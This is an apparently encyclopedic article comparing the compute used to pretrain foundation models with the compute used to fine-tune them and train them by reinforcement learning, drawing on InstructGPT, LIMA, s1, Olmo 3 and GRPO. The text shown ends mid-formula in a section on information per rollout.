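# Compute cost of pretraining versus fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in foundation models

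## The stages of training and how their compute is counted

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that a developer trains once on very broad data and then adapts to many uses. The large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants are the best-known kind. The broad training can occupy thousands of specialised processors for months. The developer then trains the model further on much narrower material until it does what the developer wants, such as answering questions helpfully, solving mathematics problems or writing working code.

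The adaptation ratio is the compute (the amount of arithmetic) used to adapt a model divided by the compute used for its broad training. For real models, it has ranged from well under 1% to several hundred percent, partly because developers have changed how they train models and partly because of differences in how compute is counted. The ratio is relevant to a general rule that these training stages may suggest, which is that once a model has general ability, adapting it to each particular goal takes little additional compute. If this rule holds, it bears on whether a system's goals and intelligence can vary independently, since if they can, we would roughly expect a small final training step to be enough to direct the same ability toward almost any goal.

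### What goes in and what comes out

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with fixed rules for combining them with an input. The input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters to improve these probabilities by some measure. The stages of training differ in the measure used and in the source of the text.

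Pretraining uses trillions of tokens of general data. It scores the model's predictions by the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and it updates every parameter. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an Italian and English model, describes a fairly small pretraining run on about 2.5 trillion tokens of web pages, educational text, mathematics, code, PDF documents and synthetic data. Continued pretraining applies the same training to an existing base model, using data from one domain or language.

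Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a base model on a fixed set of prompts with example answers. Training adjusts the parameters to make the model more likely to reproduce those answers, so it comes to respond in a similar way. Each update uses the same arithmetic as in pretraining, but SFT uses far less text.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the developer updates the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

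Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps this loop but replaces the learned judge with an automatic test. *EfficientRollout* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach in mathematics and coding, where a rule can compare the final answer with the known one or a program can run unit tests. The model attempts tasks that come with a checker, and the update changes the parameters that produced the attempts so that the model passes the check more often.

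Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) describe the loop in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. In each step, the current model makes several complete attempts, or rollouts, at every task in a batch, and a checker scores them. In one common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the trainer then subtracts the average score for the same task from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of that task's scores. The update makes attempts that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The updated model then makes the next batch of attempts.

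This loop spends compute on generating training text, which SFT does not. Because each update changes the model, it has to keep generating new attempts. Some of these attempts are wasted. If all the attempts at a task succeed, or all fail, the comparison within the group comes to zero and the model learns nothing from them, although they take as much compute as any others.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) give the standard order as pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then reinforcement learning. They also note that language-model developers don't go straight to reinforcement learning because a randomly initialised model would almost never produce an answer that earns a reward.

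### The counting rules

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. The usual estimate for training is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains the six. To process a token, the model performs one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so a forward pass costs 2N. Learning also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter and each intermediate value affected the error. Each of those two calculations costs about as much as the forward pass, and the total triples to 6N per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had arrived at the same rule a few months earlier.

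Generating text requires no backward pass, so a generated token costs about 2N.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only part of the network. For these models, N should be the number of active parameters, which *Hugging Carbon* (2026) calculates by adding the shared parameters to those of the experts each token uses. EngGPT2 has 16 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active, so training it on 2.5 trillion tokens takes around 4.5 × 10²² FLOP. Using all 16 billion parameters in the calculation would give a figure more than five times as high.

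The 6ND rule leaves out attention, the operation by which a token draws on the tokens before it. The GPT-3 paper ignored attention because it typically took less than 10% of the total compute. That was reasonable for short texts, but attention compute per token grows with the length of the text. In the formula of *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), attention takes as much compute as everything else combined once the context is twelve times the model's internal width. For a width of 4,096, common at around 7 or 8 billion parameters, that is about 49,000 tokens. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) includes attention in its count for an 8-billion-parameter model with sequences of 8,192 tokens and gets 57.9 billion FLOP per training token, 29% more than the 45 billion given by the plain rule. Its formula counts twice as much compute for attention as the one in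 *Scaling Laws*. Attention's share can be very small when the training setup limits how far back attention reaches. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses a mask to keep separate documents apart, puts attention at about 2% of pretraining FLOP.

### One step of reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning step might use a batch of 512 prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt and 8,000 tokens per rollout, or about 65.5 million tokens across 8,192 rollouts. Generating the rollouts takes 2N FLOP per token. If every token is then used in the update, that takes another 6N, for a total of 8N per token. For a model with N = 7 billion parameters, the step takes 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, as much as pretraining the model on 87 million tokens.

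Reinforcement learning often involves other networks, which add compute. Many recipes keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and penalise the model in training for drifting too far from it. The reference model processes every rollout once, which adds 2N per token. Shen and colleagues therefore use 10N per token with a reference model and 8N without one, counting tokens in both the prompt and the answer. A reward model with R parameters adds 2R per token. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO, also trains a critic, a network that estimates how well an attempt is going. If the critic is as large as the model, its forward passes and updates add perhaps another 8N. RLHF with a reference model, reward model and critic that are all as large as the model would therefore use around 20N per token, two and a half times the simplest case.

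Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, show that the method of scoring rewards can greatly change the share of compute used for updates. They trained language models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and divided the compute into generation, updates and reward scoring. For the 3-billion-parameter model with rule-based rewards, the runs that reached the highest reward used about 72% of their compute for updates. When a separate 7-billion-parameter network scored the reasoning steps instead, the share fell to about 44%. The formulas above account for nearly all of the drop, because the scoring network was more than twice the size of the model being trained. Wilhelm and Kao recommend that papers report the three parts separately, which seems right to me because two runs with the same total can consist of quite different work.

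The number of tokens the model generates can differ from the number used in the update, so *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) calculates the cost of a step as 2N times the sampled tokens plus 6N times the tokens in the update. If the trainer discards half of the rollouts because their groups provide no training signal, the cost falls from 8N to 5N per generated token. If it trains on each batch twice, the cost rises to 14N.

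Some papers count only part of this compute. *Planner-R1* (2025) calculates its FLOP from the training software's utilization figures, which cover only the parameter updates and so omit generation and the reference model's pass. Under the 10N rule, a total counted this way includes 60% of the compute.

Training only a small set of added parameters, as in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), still takes most of the arithmetic of training the whole model, because the frozen parameters must process every token and the error signal must pass back through them. Wilhelm and Kao assume that 85% of the update compute remains however few parameters are added. The GPT-3 paper's breakdown suggests a minimum closer to two-thirds, since freezing a parameter removes only one of the three equal calculations that training requires for it.

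### A 7-billion-parameter example

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 7 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, fine-tunes it on 2 billion tokens of example answers, and then runs 1,000 of the reinforcement-learning steps above. All the figures in this table are calculated from the counting rules and exclude the compute used for attention.

| Stage | Tokens | FLOP | Share of pretraining |
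| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining (6N) | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²³ | 100% |
| SFT (6N) | 2 billion | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.04% |
| RL, 8,000-token rollouts (8N) | 66 billion | 3.7 × 10²¹ | 1.7% |
| The same with a reference model (10N) | 66 billion | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 2.2% |
| RL, 32,000-token rollouts (8N) | 262 billion | 1.5 × 10²² | 7.0% |
| RL, 64,000-token rollouts (8N) | 524 billion | 2.9 × 10²² | 14% |

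The parameter count N cancels out of every ratio. For SFT, the ratio is fine-tuning tokens divided by pretraining tokens, and for reinforcement learning it is four-thirds of rollout tokens divided by pretraining tokens. Model size therefore affects the ratios only through the token counts developers choose for models of different sizes. If the developer had pretrained on 500 billion tokens, every percentage would be ten times higher, even though adaptation would use the same amount of compute.

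SFT makes up 2% of post-training compute in this example, so its balance with reinforcement learning is close to that of a real case. *mSFT* (2026) puts SFT's share at about 3% for the open OLMo 2 models.

Longer rollouts raise the ratio faster than the table shows, because attention takes more compute per token as sequences get longer. With the dimensions of the 8-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier and pretraining sequences of 8,192 tokens, the 7.0% for 32,000-token rollouts becomes about 9.5% under the 2020 formula and 11.5% under the newer one. For reinforcement learning to match pretraining compute under the plain rule, the developer would need 57 times as many rollout tokens as in the 1.7% case. Making the rollouts eight times as long and the run seven times as long would nearly reach that number.

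### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

FLOP measure the amount of computation, but developers rent hardware by the hour, and the computation a graphics processor (GPU) does in an hour can vary widely. The standard measure of this is model FLOPs utilization, which *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) defines as achieved throughput divided by the hardware's theoretical peak. The paper cites 38–43% for the training of Meta's Llama 3.1. EngGPT2's three pretraining phases averaged between 20% and 23%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% during steady pretraining and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. So even for pretraining, equal FLOP can mean a twofold difference in GPU-hours.

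Generation uses hardware less efficiently than reading a text or computing an update, which both handle many tokens in parallel. The model has to generate tokens one after another, and the processor must fetch the parameters from memory again for each one, so memory speed limits the speed of generation and much of the arithmetic capacity goes unused. *PEARL* (2026) reports a measurement from reinforcement learning with tools, where the model alternates between reading new observations and generating text. In one interval, generated tokens were 3.32% of all tokens but took 73.52% of the time. Generating a token took about 80 times as long as reading one, although the 2N rule counts the same compute for both.

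Under the 8N rule, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP in a reinforcement-learning step, but it takes a much larger share of the time. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and, with long outputs, over 90%. Their own tests gave 49% on ordinary workloads and 58% with longer reasoning. If updates run as efficiently as pretraining and fill the rest of the step, these shares give a rough factor for converting the ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining from FLOP to GPU-hours. The factor is about 1.5 for a 49% share, 2.5 for 70% and 7.5 for 90%, so the 1.7% in the example becomes 2.6%, 4.4% or 13%.

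A separate set of assumptions gives a similar result. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP to dollars by dividing by peak speed times utilization to get GPU time, then multiplying by an hourly price. They assume 15–35% utilization for pretraining and SFT. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. With the geometric mean of each range, their peak speed for the H800 GPU and a price of $2 an hour, the example's pretraining takes about 258,000 GPU-hours and costs roughly $515,000. SFT takes about 100 GPU-hours and costs $200. Reinforcement learning takes 10,300 GPU-hours and costs $21,000 with the main text's range, or 32,600 GPU-hours and $65,000 with the appendix's, which is 4% or 13% of pretraining.

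If every GPU-hour has the same price, the ratio between two stages' compute costs is the same in dollars as in GPU-hours. The two ratios differ when a developer runs generation on cheaper chips, or when the dollar figure includes expenses other than compute. GPU-hour totals also vary in whether they include startup and recovery time.

### Where continued pretraining belongs

Sources differ on whether continued pretraining is the end of pretraining or the start of adaptation, and this choice can affect the adaptation ratio more than anything else. If the example included another 500 billion tokens of continued pretraining, the ratio would be 1.6% with those tokens counted as pretraining and 11.8% with them counted as adaptation.

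*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 35,100 GPU-hours of continued pretraining (a broad phase on 974 billion tokens, an annealing phase and a long-context phase), 17,200 of SFT and 763 for the reinforcement-learning run that produced the released model. Adaptation therefore took about 18,000 GPU-hours on the narrow definition and 53,000 on the broad one. The paper does not report the compute for pretraining the original base model. Dividing the narrow adaptation figure by continued pretraining would give a ratio of about 51%, which has little to do with the compute needed to build general ability.

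The line between pretraining and fine-tuning is also unclear in the data. In EngGPT2's last two pretraining phases, 13% and 41% of the mixture, about 360 billion tokens in total, came from a collection named Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1. If the material is what its name suggests, the model was trained on far more SFT-style text during pretraining than the 2 billion tokens in the example, and all of it counts as pretraining. A low ratio for a model like this partly reflects adaptation done during pretraining.

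### What a published ratio leaves out

Most published ratios count only the runs that led to the released model. The Indic model's report is unusually explicit about this, stating that its table excludes tests, discarded runs, retries, ablations (runs that remove one component to measure its effect), experimental branches and the compute used to translate data.

FLOP counts exclude human labour. If people wrote the example's 20,000 SFT answers at a hypothetical $10 each, the $200,000 bill would be about a thousand times the compute cost of the fine-tuning and nearly 40% of the cost of pretraining. FLOP comparisons also omit the human labour in RLHF. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs fewer labels, but engineers have to build the tasks, checkers and often simulated working environments. Gholipour and colleagues note that running sandboxed tests and judge models can also delay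 a training step.

A developer who fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's answers benefits from the stronger model's training, but the compute counted for the new model covers only the small final step. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude model. Leaving out the cost of labels, environments and model-written answers mostly understates the cost of adaptation, although pretraining now uses synthetic text as well.

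Experiments are probably the largest omission. Denain and Wu, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, compared the cost of final training runs (pretraining and adaptation together) with three companies' total spending on compute for research and development.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
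| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu estimated at between $5 million and $51 million; without the Hailuo family, the share drops to about 12%. The OpenAI total comes from press reports of investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and Epoch AI had to guess that the company spread its research compute over two years. Because experiments tend to use hardware less efficiently than final runs, the final runs' share of FLOP would be higher than their share of spending. Still, the estimates would have to be very wrong for final runs to make up most of the spending at all three companies.

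This gap can change which model appears to have used more compute. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 in its final run but probably more in total development, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that R&D used roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and serving users took the rest.

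None of these estimates divides experimental spending between pretraining and adaptation. For OpenAI's o-series, its early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. How much the missing experiments matter depends on which version of the cheap-goals rule is meant. A developer who applies a working recipe to one more task pays close to the final-run cost. The first developer to make a new kind of adaptation work also pays for the failed attempts, which the estimates don't separate from other experimental spending.

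## What supervised and preference fine-tuning cost

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained in 2022 to follow instructions, is an early example of adapting a model with little compute. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the full RLHF pipeline and gives compute figures for it.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers to prompts. It first fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 passes over their example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. The reinforcement-learning stage used 31,000 prompts without human answers.

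For the 175-billion-parameter model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, while GPT-3's pretraining had taken 3,640. (One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) The two stages used 0.13% and 1.6% as much compute as pretraining. Reinforcement learning used so little partly because the reward model and the critic had only 6 billion parameters. If both had been as large as the language model, it could have used up to twice as much compute.

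The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. The smaller model is unlikely to know more, so the test probably measured mainly whether an answer did what the user had asked. On tasks that called for using only information in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

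Fine-tuning worsened performance on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), commonsense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation, losses that the longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* calls an "alignment tax". OpenAI removed most of them by mixing updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, and the figure of 60 petaflop/s-days is for this mixed version. The model still lagged behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

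The choice of examples mattered more than their number, at least on the prompts that OpenAI's customers were sending. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0. Against the model fine-tuned on the contractors' 13,000 demonstrations, the FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 model 26.8%, while InstructGPT won 73.4%.

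### Preference training without rollouts

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues, trains on the same kind of human comparisons but needs neither a reward model nor rollouts. In RLHF, the developer maximises the reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from the reference model. For any reward function r, the model π that does this best satisfies

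r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y an answer, π_ref the reference model and Z a quantity that depends only on the prompt. The standard model of human preferences uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so Z cancels out. The developer can therefore write the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities and minimise

−log σ( β log [π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] ),

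where y₁ is the answer people preferred, y₂ is the one they rejected, and σ turns any number into a probability. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with where the reference model started.

By the counting rules, DPO uses 6N of compute per token for the update and 2N for the reference model. The total of 8N is only modestly below the minimum of 10N for RLHF with a reference model. The larger savings come from training on a fixed, usually small, set of answers and from avoiding slow token-by-token generation during the run. Most accounts of DPO's compute leave out the work of producing those answers beforehand.

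### Published costs since InstructGPT

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), on a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that all post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, or about $10,000 at the report's price of $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining took 2.66 million GPU-hours, and extending the context length took 119,000.

Much more detail is available for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, which have 7 or 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU-hours for each stage. Each size comes in a Think version, which reasons at length before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Both start from the same supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning traces, which are worked solutions that include the intermediate thinking.

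The ratios below are calculated from the published figures. For DeepSeek-V3 and Olmo 3, base training includes the later stages that used selected data or longer documents.

| Model | Stage | Compute | Base training | Ratio | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT, 175B | SFT | 4.9 petaflop/s-days | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | 0.13% | Ouyang and colleagues |
| InstructGPT, 175B | RLHF | 60 petaflop/s-days | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | 1.6% | Ouyang and colleagues |
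| DeepSeek-V3 | All post-training | 5,000 H800-hours | 2,783,000 H800-hours | 0.18% | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| Olmo 3 7B, both versions | SFT on reasoning traces | 2,409 H100-hours | 244,104 H100-hours | 0.99% | Morrison and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | DPO | 286 H100-hours | 244,104 H100-hours | 0.12% | Morrison and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Further SFT and DPO | 392 H100-hours | 244,104 H100-hours | 0.16% | Morrison and colleagues |
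| Olmo 3 32B, both versions | SFT on reasoning traces | 18,070 H100-hours | 1,102,842 H100-hours | 1.6% | Morrison and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | DPO | 661 H100-hours | 1,102,842 H100-hours | 0.06% | Morrison and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | Further SFT and DPO | 1,422 H100-hours | 1,102,842 H100-hours | 0.13% | Morrison and colleagues |

In all these cases, SFT and preference training took roughly 2% or less of the compute used for base training, but the amount varied widely. The Olmo team used more than three times as many GPU-hours on SFT for its 32-billion-parameter model as DeepSeek used on all of V3's post-training, partly because the Olmo team trained on long reasoning traces. Each token of SFT on these traces took between two and three times as many GPU-hours as a token of pretraining, probably because attention takes more compute per token on long texts.

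Supervised and preference fine-tuning are also becoming a smaller share of adaptation compute as reinforcement learning grows. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), continued pretraining, SFT and preference training together took 327 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning took 1,697.

The table counts only the runs that produced the released models. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, for a total of about 37,000 GPU-hours. The final model merges two of those runs, so the 18,070 GPU-hours in the table are about half of what the search used. Evaluation, merging and checks took another 12 hours.

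Denain and Wu's company-wide estimates could not separate experimental spending on pretraining from that on adaptation, but the Olmo records do. Across both model sizes, the final DPO runs took 1,947 GPU-hours, while all DPO work, including experiments and failed runs, took 67,269, or about 35 times as much. The total was 14 times the final runs for SFT and about five times for base training. Counting development for all three stages therefore raises the combined ratio of SFT and DPO to base training from 1.7% to 5.6%.

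### LIMA and s1

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens in all, with no reinforcement learning. They made up to 15 passes through the data, which comes to at most about 0.0008% of the roughly 1.4 trillion tokens used in LLaMA's pretraining.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57%. LIMA's answer was rated equal or better in 58% of comparisons with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also beat a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues took the result as support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model learns nearly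 all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for reasoning on 1,000 difficult questions, mostly in mathematics and science, with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours, which would cost about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining Olmo 3's base model of the same size took 1.1 million H100-hours, so the s1 fine-tuning run used about 0.0006% as many GPU-hours.

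| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (starting point) | None reported | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| r1-distill, 32B | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, MATH500 is a broader set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level science questions. Budget forcing lengthens the model's reasoning at the time of use. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software prevents it from stopping and adds the word "Wait", so the extra points come from more generation rather than more training.

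The starting model had already gone through instruction tuning, so the 7 hours cover only one further round of training. Its AIME score still rose substantially, and a majority vote over as many as 64 answers from the original Qwen model did not match the fine-tuned model's score. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to reason during pretraining and that fine-tuning merely activated the ability.

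### What the examples cost and what did not improve

People wrote most of LIMA's 1,000 examples. Stack Exchange users supplied 400, wikiHow contributors supplied 200, and 150 were stories from a Reddit writing forum. Another 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks, and Zhou and colleagues wrote answers to 200 prompts themselves. They could choose highly rated answers from large public archives written by unpaid contributors. They say that the mental effort of making such examples is significant and hard to scale up.

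Most of the work for s1 took place in other models. The researchers had Gemini write traces for about 59,000 questions. Two Qwen models then attempted the questions so that the team could discard any that either model solved, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the attempts and sorted questions by subject. A model trained on the 1,000 selected traces scored 50.0% on AIME, against 36.7% for one trained on 1,000 traces chosen at random. The compute for the 1,000 traces should therefore include the compute for the whole pool.

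Google has not published the size of the Gemini model, so the compute used to generate the traces is hard to calculate. As a rough guide, if the teacher were as large as the student, generating 59,000 traces at 2N per token would take about 20 times the compute of one training pass over 1,000 traces at 6N per token. More training passes would narrow the difference, and a larger teacher would widen it.

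These figures exclude the cost of training the teacher model, and the student's results depend on which teacher is used. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a follow-up model, s1.1, that was trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini. Muennighoff and colleagues report that it did better. For a developer who can already buy access to a strong model, $14 plus the cost of the traces is a fair estimate of what the adaptation costs, but it is a poor estimate of the cost of getting the same behaviour if no such model existed.

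Producing fine-tuning data took the Olmo team far more energy than training on it. Morrison and colleagues report using about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a separate supercomputer to generate data for SFT and DPO and to filter prompts for reinforcement learning. Those processors are slower than H100s, so energy is a better comparison than GPU-hours. Under the paper's power assumptions, this work used about 2,030 megawatt-hours, compared with 1,947 for all the final training runs, including pretraining, and only about 30 for the final SFT and DPO runs. Some of the generated data served reinforcement learning, and other developers can now reuse the released datasets with almost no additional compute.

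The small datasets also left gaps. LIMA had no dialogues in its training data, and in 6 of 10 test conversations it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. Adding 30 dialogues raised the share of excellent responses from 45% to 76%, which suggests that filling this gap took little data. With 13 safety examples, LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues also found it less robust than commercial models, since an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt often led to a weak answer. The main comparison used questions, requests for advice and writing tasks, so it is limited evidence of how well LIMA handles mathematics or programming.

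On AIME, s1 scored well below r1-distill, which also used only SFT but had 800 times as many examples. Measured from Qwen's 26.7% for both, s1's 1,000 examples produced about half the gain of the larger set, or two-thirds with budget forcing. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether 1,000 examples could reach the same score.

### Requirement or choice

A low ratio of fine-tuning compute to pretraining compute can mean that adaptation needs little compute, or that developers stopped early. A finished run doesn't show whether a tenth of the compute would have done as well, or what ten times as much would have added.

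Ouyang and colleagues concluded from their work on InstructGPT that, at the time, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. If they were right, OpenAI spent too little on alignment, at less than 2% of the pretraining figure, and the ratio partly reflected that choice. Developers may keep adaptation small even when more would be useful, because human rankings are expensive or because they lack a reliable recipe. They also choose how much pretraining to do, and the ratio falls if they pretrain for longer so that a smaller network can serve users.

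A better test would hold the base model fixed, vary the amount of fine-tuning and plot performance. If performance levels off with much less fine-tuning than developers use, the task needs less than they use. If it's still rising at that amount, the published ratio reflects where developers stopped rather than how much the task needs.

Both small-data papers include some results on how performance changes with the amount of fine-tuning data. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on increasing amounts of filtered Stack Exchange data, up to a 16-fold increase, and ChatGPT's ratings of its helpfulness stayed flat. Filtering the answers for quality, by contrast, raised the rating by half a point on a six-point scale. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on all 59,000 traces instead of the selected thousand, training took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7, and the model scored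 53.3% on AIME instead of 50.0%. Scores on the other two tests differed by at most one percentage point.

These results fit the view that the requirement is small, but the s1 comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better. MATH500 leaves little room for improvement above 93%. A plateau can also result from the data rather than the task. Adding more Gemini traces brought no clear gain, but r1-distill, trained on far more traces from a different teacher, scored almost 20 points higher on AIME than the model trained on all 59,000 Gemini traces. Because the teacher and the amount of data both changed, this comparison can't show which one mattered.

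A more decisive experiment would vary the number of examples for each of several teachers, use tests with many unsolved problems, and count the compute used to generate and select the data for each point on the curve. It should score answers directly instead of relying on prediction loss, the usual measure in pretraining. InstructGPT's SFT models began to overfit by that measure after one pass through the data, but their human ratings kept improving with further passes. LIMA's prediction loss on held-out text also rose as its answers improved.

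The experiment would also need several base models. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) reports that gains from fine-tuning on long reasoning traces vary greatly between base models, and that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer do not consistently benefit. Training those smaller models on the same thousand traces would take even less compute, but it might not work at all.

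## What reinforcement learning on checkable tasks costs

Fine-tuning on a thousand reasoning traces takes a few GPU-hours, but only because another model has already learned to produce the traces. DeepSeek-R1, the teacher for s1.1, learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. DeepSeek reported that training R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 20,000 times as many as the s1 run but only about 5% of the compute for R1's base model. Some developers have since reported that adaptation took more compute than pretraining.

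### A GRPO update step by step

Many of these runs use GRPO or a close variant. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, which differ because it samples each token from its own probabilities. The two solutions that reach the known answer get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The trainer converts each reward into an advantage, a number that sets the direction and strength of the update for that solution. The trainer gives no credit for moving a token's probability past a set limit, which keeps one batch from changing the model too much.

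Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, a report on training a small web-search agent, give the formula for the advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε),

where r_i is the reward for attempt i and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the example the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one of the eight had been correct, it would have got +2.65, so rare successes count for more.

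Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. The update therefore reinforces any false start in a correct solution, and it penalizes the correct early steps of a solution that goes wrong only in its last line. These errors in assigning credit tend to average out over many rollouts, which is one reason the method needs so many.

Developers often change the formula. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its own coding models under the name Composer. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why the company no longer divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts pass the tests and one loses 0.01 for untidy style. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation gives that attempt an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had been the only one to fail the task. Cursor also removed a term that divides each rollout's update by its length, because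 that term biases how long the model's answers are.

### One bit per rollout

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning provide per unit of compute.

In pretraining, every prediction has a right answer, which is the token that actually came next in the text. Specifying one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each one. Once the model knows how common each token is, the figure falls to about 11 bits, and the preceding text lowers it further by making the next token more predictable. Ord estimates it at about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

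A pass-or-fail check gives at most one bit for an entire rollout. If the model passes with probability p, the expected information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

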